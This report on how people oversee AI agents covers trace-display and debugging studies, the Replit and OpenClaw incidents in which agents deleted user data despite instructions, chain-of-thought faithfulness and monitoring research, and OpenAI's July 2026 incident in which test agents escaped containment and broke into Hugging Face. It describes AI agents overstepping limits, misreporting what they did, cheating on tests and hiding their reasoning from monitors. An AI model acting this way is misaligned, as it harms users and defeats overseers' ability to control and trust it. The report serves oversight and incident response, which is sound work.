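For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants judged whether the answer to a finished task was correct, and could always open the original trace.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
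| Citation | A short written account, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | Requirements the answer had to meet, and assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For the aquarium question, a requirement could be that the total covers four visits, and an assumption could be that the family lives outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

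People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart can show that the agent opened a sensible page, but not that it misread the page. Participants liked that the specification listed assumptions and showed what the agent had failed to find.

The specification display's lead is uncertain. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification display's tasks may have been easier to judge. Each display also received only 23 judgements of wrong answers, and the best and worst displays differed by six judgements.

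Participants also took the longest with the specification and returned to the original trace most often when using it. On average, they liked the original trace least, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first. So a summary seems more useful for guiding readers to the steps than for replacing them. The retailer's engineer could start from a short list of requirements, each linked to the relevant steps and files.

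### Faster, but no better at catching errors

The final interface kept the original trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant text, screenshots and websites. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used a version of the original display for four answers and the new interface for the other four, with about five minutes for each.

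| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They caught each error about 40 seconds faster with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when they used the original trace.

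The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6). With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 when it was right and 4.8 when it was wrong. A team using the original trace could have caught some of the mistakes by having a second person review low-confidence approvals, but this probably wouldn't have worked with the new interface.

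Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. On the retailer's dashboard, a tick beside "deployment settings unchanged" would be dangerous if it came from the agent's summary. Software could instead show the tick only if the folder matches its last saved version, and use a different mark for anything based only on the agent's account.

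Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

### What 12 participants can show

On missed errors, average confidence differed by 1.18 points between the two displays. The pooled standard deviation was about 1.35, so Cohen's d is 0.88. Hedges' g multiplies d by a correction for small samples. With 11 missed errors per display, the correction is about 0.96, so g is 0.85, a large effect.

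An estimate of a large effect from a small sample can still be very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the new interface's effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may have saved a great deal of time or none. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface may have reduced accuracy moderately or improved it greatly.

The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. It may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats the 11 missed errors as independent when several could come from one person. The finding is a good reason to measure false confidence in later tests, though it doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

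An experiment in which 12 people each use both displays has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The vehicle experiments suggested that transparency had a benefit of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which a study this small would usually miss. Detecting it with the same reliability would require about 45 people. A company that tests an incident screen on a dozen engineers can learn where they get stuck, but it is unlikely to detect a modest change in accuracy.

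### Checks that could not reveal the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each participant did six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed; and in two, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

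Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem, they readily saw that the code was wrong.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect.

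| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code had to add up gym members' charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed that defect. In another task, the code wrongly merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended. Only one of 12 people fixed this, probably because few thought to test back-to-back classes.

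Some participants left the thinking to the agent, asking it to "check" the code or handle unusual cases without naming any. Others stopped when the automatic checks passed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some developers who use agents likewise treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

An engineer can make a general check by asking the retailer's agent whether everything is in order, or a targeted one by listing every file outside the billing code that has changed since the job began. The incident screen could help by showing which requirements nobody has tested yet. Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar but didn't try it in their study.

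Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that difference is presumably time spent repairing code, so it doesn't prove that slower checking works better. When participants resolved a defect, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A team that judged engineers' attention by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the more attentive engineers lower. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of good checking either.

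After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognizing it. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the result still supports drills in which engineers learn afterwards what they missed. Participants' confidence in wrong solutions barely changed, so a drill may improve people's checks without teaching them when to doubt their solutions.

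A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this finding is tentative. If it holds, an engineer who is careful at the start of an incident may become less so after reading a few normal steps.

Skill in the task seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively.

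### Overviews and structured views

Other researchers have tried to make traces easier to navigate. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered questions about two agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds and 80% on an existing dashboard. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, also report better accuracy and speed with a structured trace than with ordinary logs. In their earlier interviews, 12 experienced users of coding agents said they doubted the agent's summaries because these often gave no evidence that the actions had happened.

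These results are encouraging for questions whose answers are in the record, such as "since when?" or "which files?". They are less informative about diagnosis, where a responder first has to work out what to ask.

Some studies relied mainly on ratings. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed long agent runs and said that a tree of the agent's choices, including options it had rejected, helped them understand its decisions with less effort. *Graph of Trace* (2026) describes a graph that updates within about two seconds as the agent works. Experts rated the graph 4.43 out of 5 for ease of interpretation, and gave 2.51 for usability when they had only raw logs and code. The Magentic-UI results are a reason for caution about such ratings, since people in that study became more confident without catching more errors.

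### Debuggers for agents

Programmers have long used debuggers to stop a program at a chosen point (a breakpoint), inspect it and run it one step at a time. Two research tools apply this approach to agents.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for working with teams of agents that send each other messages. The user can pause the team, release messages one by one, or go back to an earlier message, edit it and rerun from there. The tool saves each agent's state before every message, which makes it possible to go back. An overview map shows a run as a column of coloured blocks, one for each message, and each rerun adds a column beside the earlier ones.

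In the first part of the study, six people each examined two failed runs for 15 minutes. They used the full tool for one run and a version without the map or the rerun feature for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about ten minutes reading before they first tried an edit. The two logs had roughly 6,400 and 7,200 words, so at 250 words a minute, reading one log once would take 25 to 29 minutes.

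In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors found in the first part and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded, both by editing a message near the start of the run. Participants rated the rerun feature 4.9 out of 5, but they often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, because a language model may respond differently each time. If the agents would avoid an error in 30% of reruns without any edit, one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked, but three successes in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

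Hutter and Pradel (2026) built AgentStepper, a tool for coding agents that has breakpoints, stepping and live editing as well. It shows a one-sentence summary of each event, written by a language model, and a history of the code changes after every tool call. Twelve students and doctoral candidates tried to understand one agent run and to find the bugs behind two failed ones. Half used AgentStepper, and the others read the logs in an ordinary code editor.

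| Measure | Logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Found the first bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the second bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Only five people in the AgentStepper group count toward the bug results, because Hutter and Pradel excluded one who already knew the two agents. They describe the difference on both bugs as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the counts, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug. The tool may well help people find bugs, but this study is too small to show that it does.

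Participants worked with recorded runs, so breakpoints, stepping and live editing can't explain the result. The history of code changes is a more likely cause. In one of the failed runs, a tool reported success although it had not changed the code. People with AgentStepper could see that the expected change was missing, while those with logs had only the success message. This is the same problem as in the shopping-cart example, except that AgentStepper showed the actual result where people would see it.

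Both bugs were also in the ordinary software around the language model, where there is a definite fault to find. The engineer at the retailer may face a harder question, such as why a model with working tools chose to edit the wrong folder. The nearly equal scores for understanding a run suggest that summaries and a better layout may not be enough to answer it. AGDebugger's first study, in which people had to explain agents' poor decisions, found no improvement in their explanations.

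### Finished runs and running agents

Someone who reviews a finished task has to decide whether to accept the result, using a record that no longer changes and usually a final answer to check. A responder has to decide whether to stop an agent while new steps keep arriving. Unfinished work can also look wrong when the agent has made no mistake. For example, tests may fail halfway through a change to the billing code and pass again once the agent has edited the last file.

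| Study | What people had to do | Did they know of a fault? | State of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI, final study | Judge an answer | No | Finished |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Accept or repair code | Only if the checks failed | Waiting for the next request |
| AGDebugger, first part | Describe errors | Yes | Finished |
| AGDebugger, second part | Steer agents to the right answer | Yes, from a list | Rerun from saved points |
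| AgentStepper, bug tasks | Find a bug | Yes | Finished |

None of these studies tested whether people stop a misbehaving agent in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people have to judge an agent's actions while it is working, because some errors escape a review of the output and some actions can't be reversed. The first Magentic-UI study came closest to testing this, since participants did other things while the agent ran. Only two of the 12 noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. A live view is therefore not a dependable way to catch important assumptions, and a list of them that stays on the screen would be safer.

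The findings about misleading records should also apply during incidents. A log entry can be wrong about a shopping cart during a run as well as after it, and a general check is no better at exposing a hidden defect partway through. A responder alerted to a problem may be more suspicious than the people who judged Magentic-UI's answers. But AGDebugger's participants also knew that the runs had failed, and they still needed to read for about ten minutes before trying a change. That would take all the time the retailer's engineer has, which is another reason for her to pause the agent first.

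Rerunning an agent is less useful during an incident. AGDebugger can restore an agent's saved state, but it can't unsend an email, and it restores a web browser only approximately. Rerunning the retailer's agent on the live system could change more files and overwrite evidence. The engineer could instead keep the original paused and run a copy in an isolated environment, with the user's prohibition restored, to see whether it still edits the deployment folder. She would need several reruns for a reliable answer, so this test is better suited to the investigation after the release is safe.

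An operator also needs to know how far back to look. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents mostly ignored it. The analysis covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often such contradictions appear in successful ones, and an alarm based on them might go off too often.

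Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which the latest steps would have been of little use to a responder. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the recent messages would have thought the agent was just waiting for a slow colleague. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, had changed anything outside it. A display that could filter the trace to external changes would have shown the responder those two actions first.

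## Replit and OpenClaw: agents' own accounts and lost instructions

Two AI agents, one in July 2025 and the other in February 2026, deleted their users' data after being told to ask first. When the users questioned them, one agent gave a false answer about whether the data could be recovered, and the other gave an answer that conflicts with its user's explanation. The public record consists mostly of the users' posts and screenshots, and neither user published a complete log.

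### Replit: a rollback that worked after all

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. SFist (2025) quotes one of the agent's standing directives as "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had also declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day of his test, he found that the agent had deleted a live database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

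The freeze existed only as text for the agent to read. In a later post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze and that the agent had just broken another one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work could reach production data. But Replit had a rollback function that could restore an earlier version of the project.

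Lemkin could see that data was missing, and he could question the agent. He asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, so his question already contained most of the explanation. The agent agreed and added some claims of its own:

| The agent's claim | How a person could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the data | Look in the database | Correct, and Masad confirmed it |
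| Rollback could not restore the data | Read the documentation or try a rollback | False |
| It had "panicked" when queries came back empty | A query log could show the empty results, but not the panic | Impossible to verify |

Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim about rollback. He posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked, although Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as something a rollback reverses. The same passage described rollback as affecting the "development environment", which could have left a worried user unsure whether it covered production data. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

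The Stack also notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell whether the freeze instruction was still in the agent's context when it deleted the data. Masad's main remedy, separating development databases from production ones, works whether the agent lost the instruction or ignored it, because an agent can't delete production data it can't access.

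### OpenClaw: four messages in three minutes

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone. After weeks of good results on a small test inbox, she gave it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent displayed its commands as it ran them, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she then ran to the Mac mini and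 killed the processes there. Accounts of the damage range from hundreds of emails to the entire inbox, so its extent is uncertain.

Yue had assumed that her instruction still applied. She later concluded that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, and that the summary had lost the instruction. That is plausible, but she also thought she might have missed one when she tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there are no public session logs and no postmortem from the developers.

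The agent's account doesn't settle the question either. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, it replied that it remembered the approval rule and had violated it. If it still had the rule while it was deleting, Yue's explanation is wrong. But her later messages may have put the rule back into its context, in which case the reply doesn't show what was there at 6:00.

The compaction summary would be better evidence. A copy of OpenClaw's documentation describes a transcript on disk that contains the conversation, tool calls and compaction summaries. If Yue's version worked this way, the summary was probably on the Mac mini, while she was looking at a chat on her phone. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* warns that when the agent runs on a remote machine, the files on the user's computer don't show its current state.

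Her stop messages also reveal a problem with how OpenClaw detects stop commands. OpenClaw (2026) expanded its list of stop phrases in a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post. The new list included "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that", which suggests that neither had worked as a stop command when Yue typed them. The software still matches only whole phrases, so "Stop don't do anything" might still reach the model as an ordinary message.

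### How often compaction loses a rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation with a simulated inbox. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction and compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. They then told it to continue, without giving permission to delete anything. Out of 100 sessions, the agent deleted emails in none before compaction and in 30 afterwards.

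The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%). Losing the rule made deletion much more likely, although most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The number may not have fallen further because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. An engineer who reminds an agent of a lost prohibition should therefore also check how the summary describes the task.

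Newer models also lose rules when they write summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, so asking a model to keep the rules isn't enough.

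Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The examples in this table are from the retailer's job:

| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Replace the date library | 6.2% |
| How to work | Run the tests after each file | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | Leave the deployment settings alone | 36.8% |

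An agent can work out much of what it is building from the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Once a summary of that conversation omits the prohibition, later summaries have nothing to restore it from.

A missing rule still doesn't prove why an agent misbehaved. In the programming tasks, the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so they still had the rules when they began. If the retailer's engineer finds that the prohibition disappeared at step 390, she should check whether the first edit to the deployment folder came before or after that step.

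*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence of cause because it tests one model continuing from another's summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek-V4's. Each condition had only 15 runs, but in a separate test GLM-5.1 broke a rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the rule was restored. An incident record should therefore name both the model that wrote the summary and the model running the agent.

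### Memory that a responder can check

The two incidents suggest five changes to how an agent's state is stored and controlled, with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions kept outside the compacted text | Controlled experiments with several models |
| Memory entries with their source and date | A retrieval test on synthetic agent records |
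| A view of what each compaction removed | A study of developers' needs and demonstrations of a prototype |
| Saved checkpoints | A successful recovery in the Replit incident |
| A stop that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message | Yue's success in killing the processes |

**Standing instructions.** Chen's method, called pinning, copies the rules to a place that compaction can't change and adds them back after every summary. Across seven models, compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 30%, and pinning returned it to zero. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long. In a separate test with three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the tasks they were allowed to do, so they weren't just refusing more often.

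Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any rules from each user message into a separate list. With the list added to the summary, agents chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Each question had two options, so 54% is close to guessing. The method depends on the small model recognizing rules, and it missed up to a tenth of them.

A pinned rule is only text, and the model may still disregard it. In Chen's tests, a message posing as an update from the operator got agents to break a pinned rule 17% of the time. A team should also use permissions to block actions that would do serious damage. The retailer could make the deployment folder read-only for this job, so the agent couldn't edit it whatever its summary contained.

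**Memory entries.** After the deletions, Yue's agent reported that it had written the approval rule into its memory as a hard rule. Someone who reads that entry months later will need to know whether the wording is Yue's or the agent's, and what prompted it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording each entry's source, time, author, supporting evidence and update history, and separating what the agent observed from what it inferred. Without such records, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), an auditor can see only the memory's current contents and cannot trace which entry led to a past action.

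An entry can have a genuine source and still be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains traceable after the booking is cancelled. An entry therefore also needs a link to any later event that replaced it. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) found that records of where information came from helped agents retrieve the right evidence from memory, but this doesn't show that people would spot a bad entry sooner.

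In the study behind *MemoSync* (2026), 12 developers wanted each output to show which memory items had shaped it and which it had violated. The paper proposes that the system judge this independently of the agent, because an agent may claim to follow a rule while breaking it. *LMLineage* (2026) demonstrates a tool that traces each sentence an agent writes back to its likely sources, even across compactions. In an example from a real OpenClaw session, the tool attributes 72% of one sentence to the user's prompt. Its unfinished evaluation will measure token savings and task completion rather than how well people diagnose faults.

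The retailer's engineer could use something simpler, such as a list of the user's instructions with the status of each. One line might read "Leave the deployment settings alone: user, step 3; missing since the summary at step 390". Software can search for the exact words, but deciding whether a paraphrase preserves a rule takes judgement. Two AI judges in the study by Salle and colleagues differed on the overall share of lost instructions, putting it at 19% and 24.5%, so the screen should let her open the summary and check.

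She can do this only if the software saves the full history. Salle and colleagues also gave agents access to a saved copy of the full history, which didn't improve their task scores and lowered one model's score on a research task from 0.38 to about 0.24. So the saved history may be more useful to the responder than to the agent.

**Checkpoints.** Lemkin's data survived because an earlier version existed, but he needed to know what it covered. A checkpoint's limits can be easy to miss. Anthropic warns that restoring a checkpoint in Claude Code skips symbolic and hard links, and that checkpoints don't replace version control. A screen could show the time of the latest restore point and list what restoring it would leave unchanged. That information should come from the backup system, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about it.

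Yue regained control only when she reached the computer. A stop button on her phone could have signaled separate software on the Mac mini to kill the agent's processes and revoke its access to the mailbox, without the model having to read anything. Yue's first message asked for an explanation, but a pause button would have let her halt the deletions before asking.

### Does written reasoning reveal why a model acted?

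A saved context can show whether a rule was present, but not why the model acted against it. The chain of thought seems to explain why. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect or predict behaviour they care about. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one isn't enough to establish the other. For example, a chain of thought could omit part of what caused an action and still reveal a plan to cheat.

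In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

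These results make silence weak evidence. Suppose the retailer's engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that instructions hidden in a file caused the edits. If the agent mentions such a cause 25% of the time when it is real, and never when it isn't, then finding no mention lowers her estimate only to 33%:

(0.40 × 0.75) / (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60) = 0.33

A mention would be much more informative, because in this example it never occurs without the cause. Her agent's true rate could differ a lot from 25%, since the experiment used older models and short questions.

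Tests without planted hints have found much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al.) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is further south than place B and whether B is further south than A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only contradictions between paired answers, while the hint test covers only cases where researchers know that something influenced the answer, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

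Model size may also matter, since *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. That makes the steps more relevant to the model's answer, but a model can follow every step it wrote and still leave out something that influenced its answer.

An operator can't yet look up a comparable faithfulness score for the model behind an agent. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI run and report faithfulness tests differently, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate research but doesn't report it systematically in its safety framework reports. An outside team has tested 18 leading models, which suggests a common comparison is feasible.

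### Reasoning without readable text

Some reasoning may leave no text to read. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in one step of computation. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. This is one reason to expect the chain of thought to contain real reasoning.

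A technique called recurrent depth reduces a model's need to write things down by sending the same information through its layers several times before it produces the next word. Suppose a problem takes 1,200 layers of calculation in sequence, and a model has 100 layers. The model has to write at least 12 words to finish with one pass per word, but could finish in three words with four passes per word.

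In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in its Astra model that would make the model reveal less of its thinking. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn's (2026) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable.

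Dong Jing (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds from the original report that OpenAI was steering the model towards fewer loops to keep its reasoning at least partly visible, and that other laboratories were discussing similar methods. These articles all draw on The Information's reporting, so they don't independently confirm the technical details. A commitment to readable reasoning also doesn't show how much of that reasoning an operator would see.

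If an agent's reasoning were hidden, a responder would learn even less from its failure to mention a cause. If an agent mentioned a real cause only 5% of the time, finding no mention of a suspected cause would lower the engineer's estimate of its probability from 40% to about 39%. Her record should include the model's exact version, because the reasoning may be less informative in the next version.

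### Why a responder should still read it

Incomplete reasoning can still expose misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that was learning to program. The model in training sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests end early instead of writing working code. The monitor caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

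That result came from a model that read every word, which a person with ten minutes may not be able to do. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the full reasoning did not help them reject wrong answers. Baker and colleagues also found that a model penalized for reasoning that looked bad learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A team should therefore be wary of a model's reasoning if the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

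In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argue that a model has difficulty hiding the working it needs for a hard problem, though it can easily omit a hint that makes a question simpler. In their experiments, models could learn to hide this working only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. An agent that plans a workaround over 20 steps is more like the hard problem, though recurrent depth could weaken this argument by letting a model do more of the working without text.

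OpenAI has also proposed monitoring the chain of thought as an alarm. A responder who is already investigating can use the chain of thought to decide where to look. The retailer's engineer could pause the agent and read the reasoning around its first edit to the deployment folder. If the reasoning mentions instructions in the new date library's documentation, she can open that file and check whether they are there. If it mentions nothing unusual, she should still check the files the agent read just before the edit, because the cause may be in one of them.

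## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: what responders knew and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but they did not connect their agents to the break-in until 20 July, nine days after it began.

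The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself. They used it to leave messages for one another, on what OpenAI calls a message board, and to reach the internet. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

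OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, lists the main events with times in UTC. It is the company's own account, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Two outside groups separately investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July.

### What staff saw

On 12 May, an agent in a training run wrote the first message, asking for a missing file. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The report doesn't say whom the team told.

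On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, apparently without the responders noticing.

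Heavy use by the agents knocked the service out late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and other evidence that someone had administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or why the agents' messages mattered. A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

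Agents regained internet access at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, where it had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI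 accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

### How long each step took

The times in the report show how much warning OpenAI had and how quickly it reacted. This section dates the breach from 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned internal information to an agent.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees board activity, around 26 May | Breach begins | About 46 days |
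| Network-scan alert, 27 June | Breach begins | About two weeks |
| Agents gain administrator access, 26 June | Responders find it, 5 July | Nine days |
| Responders open a security incident, 5 July | Breach begins | 5 days 9 hours |
| Breach begins | Alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face announces its incident, 16 July | OpenAI finds the link, 20 July | Four days |

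In late May, staff noticed the forbidden internet access around when it began, so faster detection would have helped little. In July, nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for more than a week.

During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account about eight hours later. They began stopping the runs three minutes after an agent had solved its assigned task.

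### Where understanding broke down

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These failures need different remedies, because a better alarm helps if nobody saw the sign but not if someone saw it and thought it harmless.

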